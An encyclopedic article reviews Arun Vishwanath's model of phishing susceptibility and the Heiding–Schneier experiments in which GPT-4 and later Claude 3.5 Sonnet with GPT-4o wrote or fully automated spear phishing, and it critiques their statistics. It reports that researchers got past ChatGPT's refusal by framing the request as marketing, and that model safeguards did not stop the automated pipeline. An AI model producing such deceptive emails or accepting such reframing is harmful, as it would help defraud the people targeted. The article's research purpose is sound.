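# Arun Vishwanath on social engineering and AI-written spear phishing

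## Vishwanath and his model of why people fall for phishing

Arun Vishwanath is a communication scholar who studies why people fall for deceptive messages online. In *The Weakest Link* (2022), he explains to general readers how organisations can find out which of their users are vulnerable and why. He has also worked with the security researchers Fred Heiding and Bruce Schneier, among others, to test how well phishing emails written by large language models work. These models are AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and can write, answer questions and, with the right tools, search the web.

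Vishwanath studies social engineering, which means deceiving a person, rather than breaking software, to get into a system or obtain money or information. In Barclay Damon's *Social Engineering* (2023), an episode of a law firm's podcast, he applies the term to attacks by email, text message, phone call, social media and planted USB sticks. Phishing is social engineering by message. The sender poses as someone legitimate, such as a bank or an IT department, to make the recipient click, pay or reveal information. Spear phishing is phishing tailored to a particular person or small group. The word "phishing" took on its present meaning in the 1990s, when hackers on AOL's messaging system posed as AOL employees to get users' passwords. Cedarbaum's *Can Better Training Reduce the Success Rate of Phishing Attacks?* (2023), a review of Vishwanath's book for the national security site Lawfare, reports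 that Google and CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, both attribute at least 90 percent of data breaches to phishing. Some other estimates are a few percentage points lower.

Vishwanath earned his doctorate at the University at Buffalo in 2001, according to the university's *Gone Phish N’*, and was later a tenured associate professor of communication there. He told the podcast KBKast that he was studying how technology can steer people's behaviour when the university's students received an email asking them to change their passwords. The IT department did not know who had sent it, and nobody found out how many students had complied. Vishwanath saw the email as the work of "a bad guy trying to do exactly what I was trying to do". He began copying attacks he found online and trying them on students, then on organisations and government agencies that volunteered. After the hack of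 Sony Pictures in November 2014, he approached CNN and started writing for the press. He is an alumnus of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Arun Vishwanath*, and now runs Avant Research Group, a cybersecurity research and advisory firm in Buffalo.

### How the model works

Employers mostly treat phishing as a failure of knowledge and teach their staff the warning signs. In *Suspicion, cognition, and automaticity model of phishing susceptibility*, Vishwanath, Harrison and Ng (2016) started from the problem that this training wears off as people soon return to their usual patterns of email use. They took this as evidence that habit is a cause in its own right, alongside poor thinking, and included both in their model (SCAM).

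Vishwanath's model centres on suspicion, by which he means the unease a person feels when something in a message or the circumstances around it seems off. If recipients feel this unease, they stop and check; otherwise they do what the message asks. The rest of the model explains why the unease does or does not arise.

Vishwanath's explanation starts with cyber risk beliefs, the beliefs users already hold about how risky their online actions are before any email arrives. When he asks people whether a PDF or a Word document is safer, about 80 percent of those he has surveyed choose the PDF, he told Barclay Damon, typically because it is harder to edit. But how easily a reader can edit a file has nothing to do with whether an attacker has hidden malicious code in it. People who believe PDFs are safer scrutinize them less than they should. Vishwanath counts about 15 such beliefs that strongly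 affect how closely people look at a message.

In their summary of the model, Baillon, de Bruin and colleagues (2019), in *Informing, simulating experience, or both*, explain that cyber risk beliefs influence suspicion both directly and indirectly. Directly, someone who thinks the internet is dangerous is warier of email in general. Indirectly, the belief changes how that person reads. Psychologists distinguish heuristic processing, in which people judge a message by shortcuts such as a familiar logo or an official tone, from systematic processing, in which they think about what the message contains and whether it makes sense. A strong sense of risk makes people rely less on shortcuts and think more carefully, so they notice the clues that raise suspicion.

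Someone who opens and answers email out of habit may click before thinking. Vishwanath traces such habits to weak self-regulation and believes devices encourage them. In Gambini's *Focusing on user habits key to preventing email phishing* (2015), an article for the university's news service, Vishwanath compares people who keep checking for mail to gamblers pulling the arm of a slot machine.

In an invented case, Dana, who works in a hospital's accounts office, is on a bus one morning, clearing overnight messages on her phone. One email appears to come from the payroll department, with the subject "Corrected payslip" and a PDF attached. She opens the attachment out of habit, just as she opened the six before it, without making a decision or using whatever she knows about phishing. In a second version, she pauses to think about the message but judges it by shortcuts. Her phone shows the sender's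 name but hides the full address, the logo looks right, and she believes that PDFs are harmless, so she opens the attachment.

If the same email instead reaches Dana at her desk at ten, when she has a large screen and a quiet half hour, she notices that the address does not belong to the hospital. She remembers that payroll puts payslips on a portal and has never emailed one. She feels uneasy and rings the payroll office, though she knows no more about phishing than she did on the bus. But she may read as carelessly at her desk as she did on her phone if she gets through two hundred messages a day there, or trusts the hospital's filters to catch anything dangerous.

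### The studies behind the model

In 2011 Vishwanath and four colleagues published a study of people targeted by a real phishing email. University at Buffalo's *Off the Hook! Who Gets Phished and Why* (2011) reports that their model accounted for close to 50 percent of the variance in susceptibility, or about half of the differences between people. Most people judged the email by simple cues. Threats and warnings absorbed their attention and left less of it for signs of deception. People with habitual patterns of media use and a heavy load of email were more likely to fall for it, and computer skills did not protect anyone. The model explained a lot for research on individual behaviour, but it was fitted to one set of people after one attack, which is easier than predicting who will fall for the next one.

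In 2012, the same five researchers published a survey of 321 members of a university community whom a spear phishing email had targeted. Wang, Herath and colleagues, in *Research article phishing susceptibility*, found that people who noticed the signs of deception were less likely to respond, while people who attended to the email's emotional triggers were more likely to. How much mental effort people put into the email made no significant difference. This result doesn't fit well with a theory that careful thought protects people, although the team had reservations about its measure of effort.

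Vishwanath next tested habit with simulated phishing, in which researchers or employers send harmless imitations to see who responds. In *Examining the Distinct Antecedents of E-Mail Habits*, Vishwanath (2015) found that systematic processing, or careful reading, lowered susceptibility only a little. Heuristic processing and email habits together raised the likelihood of victimisation fourfold, far outweighing that benefit. The habits were associated with two stable personality traits, conscientiousness and emotional stability, whereas the depth of processing depended on whether people felt they had enough information. Of his published results, this is the clearest reason for including habit in the model.

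He prefers simulated attacks to laboratory studies because the laboratory makes people suspicious. Participants in a typical laboratory study look at emails and say which are fake. Molinaro and Bolton (2018), in *Evaluating the applicability of the double system lens model*, analysed the judgments of ten students who sorted 40 emails, half of them phishing, into "keep" and "suspicious" folders while thinking aloud. People given such a task know that some emails are deceptive and look for them. At work they get no such warning and are busy with something else. Vishwanath therefore says, in University at Buffalo's *Breakthrough in cybersecurity is no phish story* (2016), that researchers must "play the role of the 'bad guys'". His objection is strong if SCAM is even roughly right, since a laboratory task creates the suspicion that the researcher wants to measure and keeps participants from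 acting out of habit.

*Individual processing of phishing emails* (Harrison, Svetieva and Vishwanath, 2016) gives the most detailed account of one of these attacks. The researchers recruited 194 students, average age 20, from introductory communication courses at a large university in the northeastern United States. Two weeks after signing up, each student received an email that appeared to come from the university's IT staff. The researchers randomly assigned one of four versions, which either warned of a closed account or promised a refund, with or without typing errors. The link led to a crude login page that did not hide its outside host. Within five hours, 91 students (47 percent) had entered their login details. The researchers deleted the passwords.

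The wording made no difference to the result. No student reported noticing the typing errors, and only about 6 percent recalled the sender's Gmail address, the clearest sign that the email was fake. The researchers surveyed the students afterwards and got 113 usable responses, though some analyses used only 75. They measured attention by how many elements of the email a student correctly remembered. They measured elaboration, the effort to connect those elements with what one already knows, by counting the words in each student's explanation of why they had or had not responded. Students who knew more about phishing paid more attention to the email. Students who elaborated more were less likely to fall for it, especially if they had also paid attention.

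That is what the regressions show, but the paper's abstract attributes victimisation to low attention with high elaboration, and its discussion attributes it to high attention with low elaboration. The article therefore gives three different accounts of its main finding. The statistical model was also a weak predictor. It classified 68.6 percent of respondents correctly, but 63 of the 102 were victims, so guessing that everyone had fallen for the email would have been right 62 percent of the time.

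Vishwanath and colleagues published the SCAM paper online in 2016 and in print in 2018. They tested the whole model in two experiments, with different types of phishing email. According to the University at Buffalo's summary of the results, people who believed email to be generally safe overlooked warning signs, people who went through their inboxes on autopilot felt less suspicion, and people who checked email by rote took less care. The participants filled in the questionnaire a week after the phishing email and, according to Molinaro and Bolton, answered its questions only if they recalled the message. This is a problem for the part of the model that concerns habit, because people who click by reflex are presumably the least likely to remember the email a week later.

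More generally, surveys taken after an attack make it hard to tell cause from effect. In the experiment by Harrison and colleagues, the students explained themselves after learning that the email was fake. A student who had resisted had a good reason to give and might give it at length, while one who had just handed over a password might write only "I wasn't thinking". Longer answers would then be a result of resisting, but a word count would make them look like its cause. Students who never opened the email also counted as having resisted it. The researchers randomly assigned only the wording of the email, and they found no effect from it. The experiment therefore offers only correlations for the students' habits, beliefs and care in reading, which are the substance of SCAM. Better evidence would come from measuring habits and beliefs some time before an attack that the participants do not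 expect.

### Rating the email: the V-Triad

While SCAM concerns the recipient, Vishwanath's V-Triad names three features that make a phishing email convincing. Credibility covers signs that the sender is genuine, such as the right logo on a message from a bank. Compatibility is the fit between the message and the recipient's work or life, as when someone in accounts receives a notice about an overdue invoice. Customizability covers details that suggest somebody wrote the message for this recipient, such as a name in the subject line. Employers who run simulated phishing need a tool like this because they can learn little about their staff from the click-through rate (the share of recipients who press the link) without knowing how hard the test was. The 2026 journal paper on AI-written spear phishing from Heiding's group instead lists the three parts as visibility, vulnerability and volatility,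 which contradicts both the group's 2024 paper and the Lawfare review of the book.

Researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) proposed a similar measure, the Phish Scale, in 2020. It combines a count of the cues in an email, such as a spoofed domain or a missing signature, with a rating of how well the email's premise matches the recipient's workplace. The cues fall into five categories. An email with few cues and a close match should be the hardest to detect and draw the most clicks. The researchers tried the scale in seven workplace exercises, found some support for it and described the work as preliminary.

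Cedarbaum compares the two schemes. Compatibility corresponds to NIST's match with the workplace, credibility somewhat resembles its cues, and customizability is Vishwanath's own addition. Cedarbaum also writes that Vishwanath considers both the hooks that win trust and the tip-offs that arouse suspicion, whereas NIST concentrates on the hooks. He seems to have NIST's focus backwards, because the NIST cues he describes are nearly all tip-offs, which is why an email with fewer of them is harder to catch. He is more persuasive when he says that NIST's researchers were clearer than Vishwanath about the exact scope of their testing. Heiding's group nonetheless used the V-Triad beyond staff tests, as its method for writing phishing emails by hand in a comparison with GPT-4, a large language model from OpenAI.

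### What other researchers have found

Cedarbaum makes the same complaint about the book as a whole. He approves of its practical aims, including a short cyber risk survey for diagnosing users and a critique of ordinary training and cyber hygiene (the security practices users should follow). But he writes that the book "rarely offers more than anecdotal accounts of experiments or assignments at individual organizations". He grants that Vishwanath's research papers supply some of what is missing. He asks other investigators to replicate the results and practitioners to report their own, ideally in a shared database.

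Vishwanath told Barclay Damon that companies with click-through rates below 1 percent on their in-house phishing tests had rates of 25 percent on his. The difference may show how badly companies test themselves, but it may also reflect a harder email or staff who hadn't been warned. Vishwanath says that managers often tip people off before an in-house test, and that he forbids this. An outsider cannot tell which explanation is right without the emails and the underlying numbers.

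Two large studies by other teams bear on SCAM, though both measured what employees did, not their beliefs, habits or suspicion. Baillon and colleagues used the model as part of the framework for a trial on 10,929 employees of the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs, who did not know they were taking part. Some received three emails with information about phishing, some a practice attack, some both, and the rest neither. All then received a final simulated attack. In the group with no preparation, about a third clicked and 22 percent gave away their password. Information lowered those figures by 7 and 6 percentage points, and the practice attack by 9 and 8. The combination did little better than the practice attack alone, although the team had expected it to work best.

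The researchers randomly assigned whole units of the ministry to the four groups, so the trial is good evidence that encountering phishing makes people more careful, at least for the forty days between the two attacks. A possible explanation, from SCAM, is that the experience raises people's sense of risk and they read the next message more closely. But the final email resembled the practice one in appearance and length, so some employees may simply have recognised it.

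The other study, *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026), analysed 192,840 records of simulated phishing emails that a large research university sent to 19,341 faculty and staff between 2016 and 2020. Employees who had clicked on one test clicked on the next 20 percent of the time, against 9 percent for those who had not. Most of the repeat clicking came from some employees being more prone to click all along, rather than from a habit that reinforced itself. After separating out these lasting differences, the team found that the effect of the earlier click and the training page that followed it was between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points.

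Vishwanath has long argued that some users are persistently weak links and that employers should identify them. The university's logs support the first claim but do not show why these users are weak links. Poor technical skills or a high-pressure job would produce the same records as the habits and beliefs in SCAM.

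## The 2023 experiment comparing GPT-4 with human-written phishing

In 2023 Vishwanath and four colleagues compared an email written by GPT-4 with one they wrote by hand using the V-Triad, his three features of a convincing phishing email. Fred Heiding presented the results that August at Black Hat, a security conference. BizTech's *Black Hat USA 2023* (2023) quotes his advice to people who receive an urgent email: "resist. Reflect. Take a breath." The full account, *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (Heiding, Schneier and colleagues, 2024), appeared in the journal IEEE Access that March. Newer models have long since surpassed GPT-4, so the experiment is now mainly of historical interest. The group built its later work on it, and the press repeated a figure from it.

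The researchers had expected GPT-4 to do better. They wrote the abstract for another conference talk, SEC-T's *Devising and Detecting Phishing*, before they had results. In it, they planned for 200 participants and predicted that GPT-4's emails would draw about as many clicks as those written with the V-Triad. The experiment had 112 participants, and GPT-4's email drew about half as many clicks.

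### How the researchers ran the experiment

Heiding and colleagues recruited people through flyers and mailing lists at and around a university. Sample emails in *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (Heiding, Schneier and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, show that it was Harvard. The team offered each volunteer a $5 Amazon gift card. Volunteers answered four questions about their hobbies, the brands they had bought from, the newsletters they received and the emails they liked or disliked. The team told them it would use the answers to send them "targeted marketing emails", but did not mention phishing or say that it would record clicks. After removing bots and duplicate entries, it randomly assigned the participants to four groups of about 28 people each.

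The answers showed few common interests. More than 60 percent of participants named Amazon as a brand they had bought from, while Starbucks was one of several brands that just over 5 percent named. The team chose Starbucks anyway, partly because new cafés had opened nearby, and built all four emails around a Starbucks gift to make them easier to compare. The team therefore tailored the emails very little, which made the experiment a weak test of spear phishing.

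The control group received an existing phishing email aimed at Starbucks customers. A second group received an email that GPT-4 wrote through ChatGPT. It greeted the recipient by name but did not mention Harvard, although the researchers had asked for an email to the university's students. The researchers wrote the third email by hand, using the V-Triad. It was short, with a logo, the recipient's name, a reference to Harvard students, a button to claim the gift card and an unsubscribe link. For the fourth, they revised their GPT-4 prompt until the text read well and named the university, then added a logo.

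ChatGPT refused to write a phishing email when the researchers asked for one outright, but they still got the email they needed from it. They concluded that such refusals are hard to enforce because a good phishing email differs from ordinary marketing only in the sender's intention.

All four emails had a footer stating that the message was part of a research study and did not come from Starbucks. Anyone who clicked went straight to a page that explained the experiment, and the team asked them why they had clicked. People who did not click got the same email again three days later. If they still did not click, the researchers wrote to them about a week after the first email to ask why.

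### The click-through rates

Only 77 of the 112 participants answered the researchers' follow-up and claimed their reward. The researchers suspected that the others rarely checked their email and might never have seen the phishing message, so they calculated each click-through rate twice, once for everyone and once without the people who had neither clicked nor answered.

| Email | Clicked, counting everyone | Clicked, without the silent non-clickers |
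|---|---|---|
| Existing phishing email (control) | 19% | 28% |
| GPT-4 | 30% | 44% |
| V-Triad | 69% | 79% |
| GPT-4 with V-Triad | 43% | 81% |

The second calculation can only raise the rates, because it removes people who did not click and keeps everyone who did. Some of those it removes may have been the most careful participants, who had just received a dubious gift card offer and may have distrusted a follow-up email about another gift card. The researchers assured them that this one was real, but a phisher would do the same. The first calculation understates the rates, because it counts people who never saw the email as having resisted it.

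This uncertainty matters most for the combined email. The share of each group that stayed in the second calculation, found by dividing the lower rate by the higher one, is about 87 percent for the V-Triad group, about two thirds for the control and GPT-4 groups, and a little over half for the combined group. Among people who did not click, roughly eight in ten did not respond in the combined group, compared with four or five in ten in each of the others. That difference may be chance in groups this small, but it is why the combined email's range is so wide.

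Heiding and colleagues conclude that combining GPT-4 with the V-Triad did almost as well as the V-Triad alone, or better. This is true only of the higher rates, which are 81 percent for the combined approach and 79 percent for the V-Triad alone. When all participants are counted, the rates are 43 percent and 69 percent, and GPT-4's help appears to have made the email less effective.

Roughly five people clicked on the control email, eight on GPT-4's, twelve on the combined one and nineteen on the V-Triad one. With 28 people in a group, the 95 percent confidence interval, or the range of true click rates that fit the data reasonably well, runs from about 15 to 47 percent for GPT-4's email and from about 49 to 82 percent for the V-Triad one. The gap between those two emails is therefore unlikely to be luck. But the interval for the control email, about 8 to 36 percent, overlaps heavily with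 GPT-4's, so the experiment cannot show that GPT-4 wrote a better phishing email than the one the team found online. The researchers had calculated that they needed 100 to 125 participants, but they had assumed a large effect.

Heiding and colleagues compare their result with a test by IBM's X-Force security team, in which human writers also did better than a GPT model. The humans were only slightly better in IBM's test, whereas the V-Triad email drew about twice as many clicks as GPT-4's.

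### Why people clicked

The researchers sorted the participants' explanations into six pairs of opposites, such as a trustworthy or suspicious sender and relevant or irrelevant targeting. The same feature often drew opposite reactions. One participant wrote of the gift card, "I wanted the reward and appreciated the gift", while another objected that "The company would never give away things for free". Eight people, or 7 percent, found it odd that the email had not come from a Starbucks address, though the researchers note that some may have checked the address only after being asked about the email. A similar share recalled the sender's Gmail address in the 2016 experiment by Harrison and colleagues.

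The team concludes from these answers that a one-size-fits-all approach fails for both deceiving people and training them, and that attackers and trainers should personalise what they send. The answers do show that people react differently to the same offer, which fits Vishwanath's view that suspicion depends on the beliefs a person already holds. But to show that personalised emails work better, the researchers would have had to send some people offers matched to their own answers and others unmatched offers. Also, as in the 2016 experiment, people explained their reactions only afterwards.

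### Four emails or four methods

Heiding and colleagues present the experiment as a comparison of methods for writing phishing emails, but everyone in a group received the same email, apart from details such as the recipient's name. The team wrote or collected three more emails of each kind for a separate test of whether language models could detect phishing, but did not send those to participants. If one email did better than another, the reason may have been the method or any other difference between the two emails.

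The V-Triad email had a logo and, unlike GPT-4's email, mentioned Harvard. A student is more likely to believe a Starbucks offer to Harvard students than a general one. The researchers note that small changes to their request solved this problem, as the combined email showed, but they still sent the GPT-4 group the version without the university's name. GPT-4's low click rate therefore partly reflects how little work they put into that email. They wrote the V-Triad email with care, and the inventor of the V-Triad was on the team.

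The logo and the university's name cannot explain the whole difference. The combined email had both, but it still did much worse than the V-Triad email when all recipients are counted. It also asked recipients to sign in with their university account, which may have put some of them off. An experiment with one email per method cannot separate these explanations. A better design would use many emails from each method, so that one weak or lucky email could not decide the result.

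In *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) later graded their AI-written emails from 2023 by how much they needed changing. They gave the top mark, meaning no changes were needed, to 25 percent of these emails, compared with 71 percent of the emails from their 2024 experiment. The other 2023 emails received the two lowest marks, with 50 percent getting one and 25 percent the other. Four emails would produce exactly these proportions, so probably only one 2023 email received the top mark.

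### The researchers' replies

Heiding and colleagues accept that the footer may have changed what people did. Some might have clicked because they knew the email came from a study, and others might have ignored it for the same reason. But the researchers expected few people to read that far, and only one participant mentioned the footer. They mainly argue that the footer and the sender's address were the same in all four emails, so neither should matter much when comparing the groups.

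This reply works if a shared feature changes every group's rate by about the same amount, but the participants' shared expectations probably did not. All of them had signed up for a Harvard study, were waiting for a gift card and had agreed to receive marketing emails. An email that offered a gift card and mentioned Harvard matched what they were expecting better than one that offered a gift card without mentioning Harvard. Their expectations would therefore have helped the V-Triad and combined emails more than GPT-4's, and widened the gap the researchers wanted to measure.

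The reply also doesn't support the rates themselves. Vishwanath objects to laboratory studies because they make people suspicious, but this experiment may have made people less suspicious by telling them to expect commercial offers from strangers. In an estimate of attackers' costs that preceded its later profit model, the team concedes that ordinary phishing probably draws fewer clicks in real life than its control email did. There it also puts the V-Triad's success rate at 66 percent, below both of the rates it had measured.

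A click also doesn't mean that an attack succeeded. In the Dutch ministry trial by Baillon and colleagues, some employees clicked but did not give away their password. The Harvard experiment did not measure what people did after clicking.

### Where the 60 percent figure came from

Heiding, Schneier and Vishwanath brought these rates to a wider public in *AI Will Increase the Quantity—and Quality—of Phishing Scams*, published in Harvard Business Review on 30 May 2024. They wrote that 60 percent of participants in research they had published earlier that year fell for "AI-automated" phishing, a rate they called comparable to that of messages by human experts.

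Further down, they give 37 percent for GPT-4's email, which they label "automated", 74 percent for the V-Triad email, and 62 percent for the combination, which they label "semi-automated". The 60 percent therefore fits the combined email, which was not automated because people had helped to shape it. The email that GPT-4 wrote alone did half as well as the human one. According to the article, experts edited what GPT-4 had written for the combined email, but according to the journal paper, they mostly revised their request.

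The three percentages are the exact midpoints of the ranges in the journal paper; 62, for example, is halfway between 43 and 81. But the two ends of each range come from dividing the same number of clicks by different numbers of people, so the midpoint is not the click-through rate of any actual group. This makes little difference for the V-Triad email, which has a narrow range, but it hides nearly all the uncertainty for the combined email. Counting everyone would have given a rate of 43 percent for the combined email.

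In December 2024, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues described the earlier evidence more accurately in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*. They wrote that in several studies from the year before, AI models had needed human help to match experts.

By then the 60 percent figure, which rested on about a dozen clicks on one email, had spread. Business Insider's *Online scams might soon just be a battle between AIs* (2024) repeated it four days after the article appeared, as the share of participants "duped by AI-automated phishing emails". It credited the study to Harvard Business School, although Schneier taught at the Harvard Kennedy School and Vishwanath ran his own firm. A week later Sjouwerman (2024), in *Bruce Schneier*, reprinted the figure on the blog of KnowBe4, which sells phishing training. The same blog had supplied the experiment's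 control email. Sjouwerman recommended the article to security managers as "the best budget ammo" he had seen in years.

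## The 2024 experiment on fully automated spear phishing

In the 2023 experiment, GPT-4's phishing email was weaker than the one Vishwanath and his colleagues wrote by hand. The following year, the group built a system that could carry out a spear phishing campaign by itself and tested it on volunteers. Heiding and colleagues released the results as a preprint in December 2024. The journal version, published in Expert Systems with Applications in 2026, lists Vishwanath's contributions as supervision, conceptualization and methodology. Heiding, Simon Lermen, Andrew Kao and Claudio Mayrink Verdun carried out the investigation and wrote the first draft.

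The system searched for public information about a person, built a profile, wrote an email, sent it and recorded whether the recipient clicked. OpenAI's GPT-4o searched for the information, a step security researchers call reconnaissance, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the emails. The models' safeguards did not prevent the study. Both models are now more than two years old and much weaker than current ones.

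"Fully automated" describes the work on each target. People still chose the models and put considerable effort into the instructions, which drew on the V-Triad and other research on persuasion. Volunteers also gave their university and field of work when they signed up, and the system used these details to find the right person. Heiding and colleagues rated 88 percent of the profiles as accurate and sufficient. Another 8 percent described the right person but contained little useful information, and 4 percent described somebody else. An attacker who started with only an email address would probably make more mistakes. The paper compares the 88 percent with 25 percent in 2023, but the earlier figure is the grade for the wording of emails, not for profiles.

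### Results of the trial

The team recruited 101 people much as it had in 2023, again without mentioning phishing, and randomly assigned them to four groups. The paper reports the results as percentages, and the counts below are calculated from them.

| Email | People | Clicked | Click-through rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted spam (control) | 26 | 3 | 12% |
| Human experts | 24 | 13 | 54% |
| Fully automated | 26 | 14 | 54% |
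| Automated, with human-in-the-loop | 25 | 14 | 56% |

The control email was ordinary spam about an academic event, and the researchers had expected fewer than 5 percent of people to click on it. The fully automated emails drew 14 clicks and the control email drew three. Even with groups this small, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference in click rates is roughly 20 to 65 percentage points.

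Heiding and colleagues also conclude that the automated emails performed "on par" with those of human experts. The evidence for this is much weaker. The two rates are almost identical, but the 95 percent interval for the difference between them extends about 28 percentage points in either direction. Even if the automated emails were far worse or far better than the expert one, a trial of this size could easily produce similar rates. As in 2023, the researchers had recruited only enough people to detect a large difference between groups, and showing that two methods are equally good requires many more. To narrow the interval to 10 points either way, they would have needed about 190 people in each group.

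The AI also wrote a separate email for each person, using that person's profile, while the experts wrote one email for their whole group and changed only details such as the recipient's name. The experts' email was supposedly from a researcher at a well-known university and offered a place on a multidisciplinary research project. The trial therefore cannot show how well experts would have done if they had researched each target.

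A formatting error complicates the comparison further. In 11 of the 24 expert emails, the link covered the last part of the message instead of only a few words. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked, compared with five of the other 13 (38 percent). Heiding and colleagues suggest that the larger link may have caught people's attention, or that the mistake may have made the email look more human. They say the difference is not statistically significant and may be noise. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in eight. If the error did help, the experts' 54 percent is too high, and the email they meant to send did worse than the AI's, though only 13 people received that version.

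In the human-in-the-loop group, two of the researchers checked the AI's work and could correct it before each email went out. They changed the text of 48 percent of the emails and the profile for 8 percent. Three quarters of the text changes were small, such as replacing a word or two, and the researchers doubted that all of them were necessary. The checked and unchecked emails drew 14 clicks each, so the trial showed no benefit from checking, though it was too small to rule one out.

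The time saved is easier to establish. Checking and correcting each automated email took an average of 2 minutes 41 seconds. When two of the researchers did all the work by hand for four targets, they needed about 34 minutes per target, including more than 23 for research. Four targets is a small sample, but the gap is so wide that a larger one would be unlikely to close it. Without any checking, an automated email cost about four cents in fees to the AI companies.

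Afterwards, about 40 percent of the people in the two AI groups who explained their reaction said that the personal details had made them trust the email, compared with about 20 percent in the expert group and nobody in the control group. These answers support the customizability part of the V-Triad better than anything in the 2023 experiment, where the emails contained hardly any personal details. But the team sorted the answers by discussing them, and didn't check whether independent readers would sort them the same way.

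As in 2023, the participants were expecting marketing emails, so the click-through rates are weak evidence of how often such an attack would work on the public. The trial also measured only whether people clicked. Heiding and colleagues list what people do next, such as entering their account details, as a subject for future work.

### The profit model

Heiding and colleagues also argue that automation makes spear phishing far more profitable. Their model estimates a phisher's hourly earnings minus the hourly wage from an ordinary job. The income from an email depends on the chance of a click, the conversion rate (the share of clicks that end in money for the attacker) and the payoff from a successful attack. They took a payoff of $136 from industry estimates. They found no credible conversion rates for phishing, so they used three from legitimate marketing: 0.6 percent for real estate, 2.35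 percent for the median industry and 7.9 percent for food and drink. For wages, they used the US average of $34.55 an hour and a global average of $2.25.

At the middle conversion rate, an automated email brings in $136 × 0.538 × 0.0235, or about $1.72. Subtracting five cents for running the AI and sending the email leaves $1.67. In the model, each automated email takes one minute of human time, so a phisher can send 60 an hour and make about $100. Subtracting the US wage leaves a profit of about $66 an hour. An expert email earns about the same, $1.72 after costs, but takes 30 minutes. Two emails an hour bring in $3.44, about $31 less than an ordinary job would pay.

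Almost the whole difference comes from those 30 minutes, which do not match the experiment, where the experts wrote one text and sent it to 24 people. The paper does not spread the half hour over all 24, but its figures allow the calculation. The group would bring in about $41 per half hour, or $83 an hour, for a profit of about $48. With 30 recipients, the expert would earn slightly more than the automated system.

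Heiding and colleagues reply that one text will not suit large, mixed groups. Their research offer worked because everyone in the trial belonged to a university, and they expect that it would fail in a company. They are probably right, and an expert would have to write separate emails for medical students, engineers and office workers. But this justifies including half an hour of work per group, whereas the model includes half an hour per person. That would be reasonable if the expert researched every recipient, but then the model could not use the 54 percent click-through rate, because nobody in the trial received an email written that way.

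The one minute of human time per automated email is also an assumption. If the phisher needed two minutes, the profit would fall from $66 an hour to about $16. For the human-in-the-loop method, the paper elsewhere reports 2 minutes 41 seconds per email, but the model uses 4 minutes 24 seconds. At that speed, the method would lose about $11 an hour at the US wage, yet the paper reports a profit of $7.40. The team probably averaged the hourly profit of each email, which gives extra weight to emails that were quick to check.

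The researchers also estimate that building the system takes 260 hours of an engineer's time, which costs $16,120. At the global wage, a phisher would have to target 2,832 people to recover that cost at the high conversion rate, 9,878 at the middle rate and 45,860 at the low rate. The paper's discussion section gives 2,859 instead of 2,832.

Heiding and colleagues add that for groups of around 5,000, automation is more profitable than expert phishing at any of the three rates, but their own figures contradict this. At the middle rate, an automated campaign against 5,000 people would not yet have paid for the system, whereas the expert would make a profit of $1.20 an hour. On the same figures, automation becomes more profitable than the expert at roughly 15,500 targets, even with the full half hour charged to every expert email.

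According to the abstract, AI raises profits by up to 50 times in large campaigns. This ratio means little when the profit from expert phishing is close to zero. At the global wage, automated phishing earns about 36 times as much per hour as the expert at the high conversion rate and about 80 times as much at the middle rate. At the US wage, the expert loses money, so a ratio of profits is meaningless.

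The researchers acknowledge that their profit estimates are probably too high, because the model leaves out the time an attacker needs to turn a click into money. They also expect profits to fall if people adapt to the new attacks. Their firmest result is that an AI can do in seconds, for a few cents, what takes a person half an hour. A criminal's gain from this would depend on conversion rates that nobody has measured.

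### Later trials on real recipients

Weinz, Zannone and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Emerging Phishing Threats*, tested AI-written phishing on employees of three companies, mostly in Europe. They gave public information about each company to a free version of ChatGPT, older and weaker than the models in the 2024 experiment, and had it write an invitation to a staff survey. Everyone in a company received the same invitation. The researchers compared it with a conventional phishing email about a blocked account and counted clicks only among people who had opened the message.

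The results differed widely between companies. At the medium-sized company, 31.5 percent of those who opened the AI-written email clicked, compared with 3.9 percent for the conventional email, and 59 people gave away their login details. At the largest company, the conventional email had the higher click rate, at 8.1 percent compared with 4.5 percent for the AI-written one. At the smallest, eight of the 12 people who opened the AI-written email clicked, too few to support any conclusion.

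Weinz and colleagues suggest that a survey about the company's concerns meant more to people in a close-knit firm than to employees of a multinational. The conventional email also asked people to set up two-factor authentication, which staff at the medium-sized company already had. The researchers chose not to compare the two emails statistically because their requests were so different. The trial is therefore more informative about how well a message fits its readers, which Vishwanath calls compatibility, than about whether a machine or a person wrote it. Even at the largest company, where the result was poor, the researchers obtained the login details of 243 people with a single email that cost almost nothing to write.

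In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) describe a much larger test of individually tailored phishing emails. It included 7,741 staff at the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany and was part of the university's regular security training. An automated system wrote individual emails to 3,310 people for whom it could find public information. A senior researcher wrote individual emails to another 100, spending five minutes on research and two on writing for each. The rest received one of two generic emails, one written by a person and the other by an AI.

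About 10 percent of people clicked on the automated individual emails, 24 percent on the researcher's and 4 percent on the generic ones. This is a fairer comparison of machine and expert than the 2024 trial, because both tailored every email and had the same public information. The expert did clearly better, but the automated system used small models that can run on an attacker's own hardware. These were considerably weaker than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and in a small side test ChatGPT produced better profiles than they did. The trial doesn't show how the expert would compare with the best models.

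Czybik and colleagues report that individual tailoring multiplied the click rate by 2.74, while BIFOLD's *AI Goes Phishing*, a statement from the Berlin research institute where several of them work, gives a factor of 2.4. Both figures compare people who had public information online with a generic-email group made up mostly of people who had none, and the two groups may use email differently. The researchers also sent generic emails to about 600 people with public information, and between 3.3 and 7.6 percent of them clicked, depending on the email and on how much information there was. The average is about 6 percent, which would put the factor for tailoring closer to 1.7.

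More information did not make the automated emails more effective. Among the third of recipients with the longest profiles, 6 percent clicked, compared with 12 or 13 percent of the others. Czybik and colleagues found that when the models had more material, they paraphrased more and kept fewer of the details that make an email seem personal. People with a large public presence may also be warier of strangers' emails, though their response to the generic emails did not clearly differ from their colleagues'.

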